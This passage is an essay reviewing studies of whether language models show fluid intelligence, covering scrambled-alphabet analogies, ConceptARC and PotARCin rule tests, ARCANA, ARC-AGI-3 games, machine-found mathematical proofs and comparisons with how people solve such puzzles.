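Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already answered Hodel and West, and an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell on scrambled alphabets, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They attributed the models' failures to difficulty with counting. To use a scrambled alphabet, a model has to work out each letter's position, and language models of the time were bad at counting items in a list. When GPT-4 could write and run code, which it used only to look up positions,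 it did about as well as people. Its mistakes were also similar to people's. About 46% of them followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier paper.

However, when GPT-4 worked without code, the researchers told it to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with code usually reasoned at length first. This longer reasoning may explain part of the improvement.

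Some recent language models can solve nearly all of these problems, but not all can. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 problems each in a scrambled alphabet. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the problems with one-letter steps and 97% of those with two-letter steps. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, solved 59% and 30%. People in the earlier study had solved 51.5% of the problems with two-letter steps.

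The models of 2023 were brittle, as Lewis and Mitchell argued, but Webb and colleagues were right that the models' failures did not reflect a permanent limit. Even the scrambled alphabet may no longer be new to models, though, because Long and colleagues used a single arrangement of the letters from a test that was already public.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can also get the right answer from a rule that the designer didn't have in mind. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), by Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell, introduced puzzles that are well suited to detecting this, because each focuses on one simple idea, such as "inside" or "above". GPT-4 scored below 30% that year on 15 of the benchmark's 16 concepts.

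Beger and colleagues gave all 480 puzzles to three models from 2025 and asked for the rule as well as the output grid. They judged every rule by hand and compared the results with rules people wrote in the 2023 study. One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by color code, and remove the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but only because of which digits happened to stand for which colors.

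| | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grids | 76% | 60% | 55% | 73% |
| *Share of correct grids with:* | | | | |
| The intended rule | 73% | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| Another rule that fits the examples | 21% | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| A rule that doesn't fit the examples | 6% | 8% | 9% | 4% |
| No rule that the researchers could classify | 0% | 0% | 1% | 19% |

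o3 is slightly ahead of people if we count every correct grid. If we count only correct grids with the intended rule, o3 gets 55% of the puzzles and people get between 54% and 68%, depending on how we count the answers nobody could classify. The comparison isn't quite fair to o3, which received digits while people saw pictures. People who worked from digits might also have noticed patterns in the numbers, but no one has tested this.

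Examples alone never determine which rule is right, so an unintended rule is not necessarily a mistake. But a rule about color codes is still a poor choice, because it can give a different answer if someone changes the codes. Such rules may be one reason GPT-5.2's scores fell when symbols replaced the digits.

By contrast, the models' scores on pictures understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 produced 29% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. For Gemini, the figures were 6% and 24%. The models often understood what to do but couldn't produce the correct grid, partly because they misjudged the size of the grid.

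Beger and colleagues found that more than 90% of the output grids they examined matched the model's stated rule, which suggests that the models usually used the rules they stated. But the rules varied between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times each, they put a model's rule in the same category all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles.

### One rule, five uses

Someone who has understood a rule should be able to do more with it than apply it once. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five other uses of the rules in ARC-AGI-1. In the invented task from earlier, where a blue shape flips from left to right and turns red, they would be:

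| Use | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that flips any such shape and turns it red |
| Classification | Decide which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule |
| Constrained generation | Make up a new pair that follows the rule |
| Editing | Repair a pair in which, say, one cell has stayed blue |
| Inversion | Start with a red output and work out a possible input |

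They gave the 400 public training tasks to five models: MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models produced the correct output grid for 63% to 89% of the tasks, but succeeded at all five uses for only 21% to 58%. The gap between these two rates was 25 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model. On 50 new tasks that the researchers wrote, the models succeeded at all five uses only 1% to 8% of the time.

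The drop looks worse than it is, because the model has five chances to fail instead of one. If a model succeeded at each use 90% of the time and its failures were independent, it would succeed at all five only 59% of the time. To separate this effect from a real difficulty with new uses, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had already passed every test. At least one failure occurred in 25.5% of trials that tested each of the five uses once, and in 20.2% of trials that tested a single use five times. So most of these failures came from inconsistency across repeated attempts, which *ConceptARC at Scale* had also found, and only a few came from having to use the rule in a different way.

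Beger and colleagues also report that when a model had written a correct program but got another use of the rule wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. This figure was almost bound to be low, because an answer that breaks the rule can't agree with a correct program for it. It would be more useful to know how often models with a correct program fail at the other uses.

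MiniMax beat Kimi on ordinary output grids, 73% to 63%, but Kimi scored 39% on all five uses, compared with MiniMax's 21%. If output grids were a good measure of how well a model understands a rule, the ranking should not have changed so much.

We can conclude less from the low scores on the new tasks for two more reasons. The researchers mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort to save money. They also didn't test people on the five uses, so nobody knows how far 8% is below a human score. They kept a new task if at least one of two or three colleagues could produce its output grid, which is much easier than the five uses.

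Arkoudas and Batzoglou found a similar inconsistency in logic. Models often wrote proofs containing a faulty step that they rejected when given that step alone. People can do this too, but the inconsistency is a reason to doubt that a correct answer in one format guarantees a correct answer in another.

### From melting ice to colored grids

PotARCin stays close to the original puzzles. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) departs much further from them, with 200 grid puzzles based on real things such as pulleys, shadows, candles and cats. In one, teal cells stand for ice and red cells for hot water. Where they touch, both turn blue, which stands for cold water. There are as many cold-water cells afterwards as there were ice and hot-water cells combined. Noticing that the picture resembles melting ice makes the rule much easier to find.

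Eighty undergraduates gave 1,659 answers, with one try at each, and 58% were right. Forgiving small slips, such as one misplaced cell, raises the figure to 69%. GPT 5.2 solved 48% (51% with slips forgiven), Gemini 3 Pro 29%, Grok 4.1 Fast 19% and Claude Opus 4.5 7%, even though each model had up to twelve attempts in several formats.

The models have certainly read about ice and pulleys, so missing knowledge can't easily explain their failures. They had to recognize ice and pulleys in a grid of colored cells. On the pulley puzzles, Gemini identified the pulley every time and got 67% of the answers right, while GPT never identified it and got none right. People who found a correct analogy also tended to answer correctly.

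A few of the puzzles are so far-fetched that they hardly test the same ability. One represents Kepler's law that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and only one of the six people who tried it succeeded. A single author graded all the answers, which could have introduced bias, but a gap of 30 or 50 points is too large for biased grading to explain.

Models have improved so much since GPT 5.2, which had a gap of about 10 points, that GPT-6.2 may well do better than the average undergraduate on the whole test. A harness that combined GPT 5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro solved 9 of 17 puzzles that Chen and colleagues had picked mostly for their difficulty.

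### Evidence from problems nobody had solved

The studies so far give reasons to distrust a high score, but the best models have since passed tests where a high score is much harder to dismiss. GPT-6.2 solves nearly all of ARC-AGI-2, where most puzzles combine several rules. In a simple puzzle about the top and bottom objects, an unintended rule can easily give the right answer by accident. This should happen much less often when two or three rules interact and every cell has to be right.

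ARC-AGI-3 is an even stricter test. Its hidden games are designed to differ from the few public ones, which makes practice on the public games less useful. A player also uses each rule both to predict what a move will do and to work backward from a goal to the moves that reach it. If the rule is wrong, the next screen may well not match what the player expected.

ARC Prize examined how GPT-6 Astra won almost all of these games. It found that GPT-6 Astra built a compact symbolic model of each unfamiliar game, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the game and plan its moves. For instance, if crossing a striped cell rotates a shape, it might write something like "stripe: turn shape 90°" and then count the crossings it needs. This is rule induction in the full sense, and GPT-6 Astra also had to find its own examples, which no matrix test requires.

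ARC Prize didn't grade these rules one by one the way Beger and colleagues did for ConceptARC, so we don't know how many of them the designers intended. But Astra's rules had to work over many moves and several levels, and a player relying on accidental patterns would be unlikely to win in fewer actions than most people need.

Unsolved problems in mathematics give even better evidence of novelty, because a model can't have been trained on a solution that nobody had found. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the reasoning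 is checked as well as the conclusion. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

It's less clear how much of the credit belongs to the model, because Alpöge guided the approach, and choosing a promising approach is a large part of solving a problem like this. But OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved other open problems in mathematics by the summer.

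A problem tests fluid intelligence (Gf) if the solver has not already learned a solution to it, however much else the solver has learned. These proofs rely on a vast knowledge of mathematics, and so on crystallized intelligence (Gc), but human mathematicians rely on such knowledge too, and nobody concludes that they lack fluid intelligence.

Chollet and colleagues raised a better objection in January 2026. They argued that AI can reliably handle any field in which the training data covers enough of the relevant knowledge and a computer can check the answers. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well, so success there doesn't show that a model could do the same in a field with little written about it. Results on the hidden games answer this objection better than results in mathematics, because the games' specific rules appear in no textbook, although developers may have trained their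 models on many other games.

### Whether machines reason as people do

The claim that a machine has fluid intelligence can mean that it solves new problems, that it solves them the way people do, or that it learns from as little experience as people need. The evidence that the best models solve new problems is now very strong, but it doesn't show that they solve them the way people do or learn from as little experience.

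Comparing machines with people requires knowing how people perform. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 260 people a test called CogARC, made up of 75 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, and recorded every change they made to their grids. The 40 people who worked under supervision solved an average of 90% of the tasks within three attempts, and the 220 who worked online solved 80%. In the online group, individual scores ranged from 14% to 100%, and the share of people who solved a given task on the first attempt ranged from 12% to 98%.

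People thought longer before starting harder tasks, but neither the size of the grid nor the number of changes it needed significantly distinguished hard tasks from easy ones. This is what one would hope for from a test of rule discovery.

Different people also made the same mistakes. In one task, which was to complete a rotating pattern, 54 people answered correctly on their first attempt, but more people gave one of three particular wrong answers. Ahn and colleagues think such errors come from inductive biases, the preferences that allow people to learn a rule from very few examples. So finding an unintended rule doesn't prove that a solver lacks fluid intelligence, or many of these people would lack it too.

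But people and models seem to come up with different kinds of rules. In the ConceptARC study, people's rules were much more likely to mention objects and shapes, while the models' rules were more likely to mention cells, rows and values. Their scores also differed by type of puzzle. People solved 89% of the puzzles about cleaning up a messy picture, while o3, working from digits, solved 47%. On the puzzles about counting, people solved 61% and o3 solved 80%.

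These differences may be smaller in newer models, and some of them come from the format, since a solver that receives rows of digits will naturally describe rows and values. There is little reason to expect Astra's shorthand to resemble what goes on in a person's head, even if both lead to the same moves. None of this matters much for judging what a machine can do, but it matters more for predicting where the machine will fail, because people's mistakes are then a poor guide.

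### How much experience they need

Over the session, the people in CogARC started drawing their answers sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly, perhaps because they were tired. Every task had its own rule, so they could carry little over from one to the next. Evidently people don't need to practice on dozens of ARC puzzles to become good at them, and can solve most of them from a handful of examples.

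The best models have caught up with people in how little experience they need within a test. They get the same few examples as people in the grid puzzles, and Astra usually needed fewer actions than people did in the games.

A high score is weaker evidence of fluid intelligence if we also count what a system learned before the test, as Chollet's definition of intelligence does. Language models have trained on far more text than any person could read, and their training probably included many puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Systems that start with very little prior knowledge do much worse. CompressARC, for example, solved 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

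That comparison slightly favors people, since CompressARC was trained on only one puzzle, while an adult has spent decades looking at objects and moving them around. Evolution may also have given people some of their preferences at birth. It isn't obvious how to weigh years of seeing and handling things against trillions of words. A fairer test would train a model on roughly what a person sees, hears and reads by the age of 20, then give it the hidden puzzles. None of the models in these studies was trained this way.
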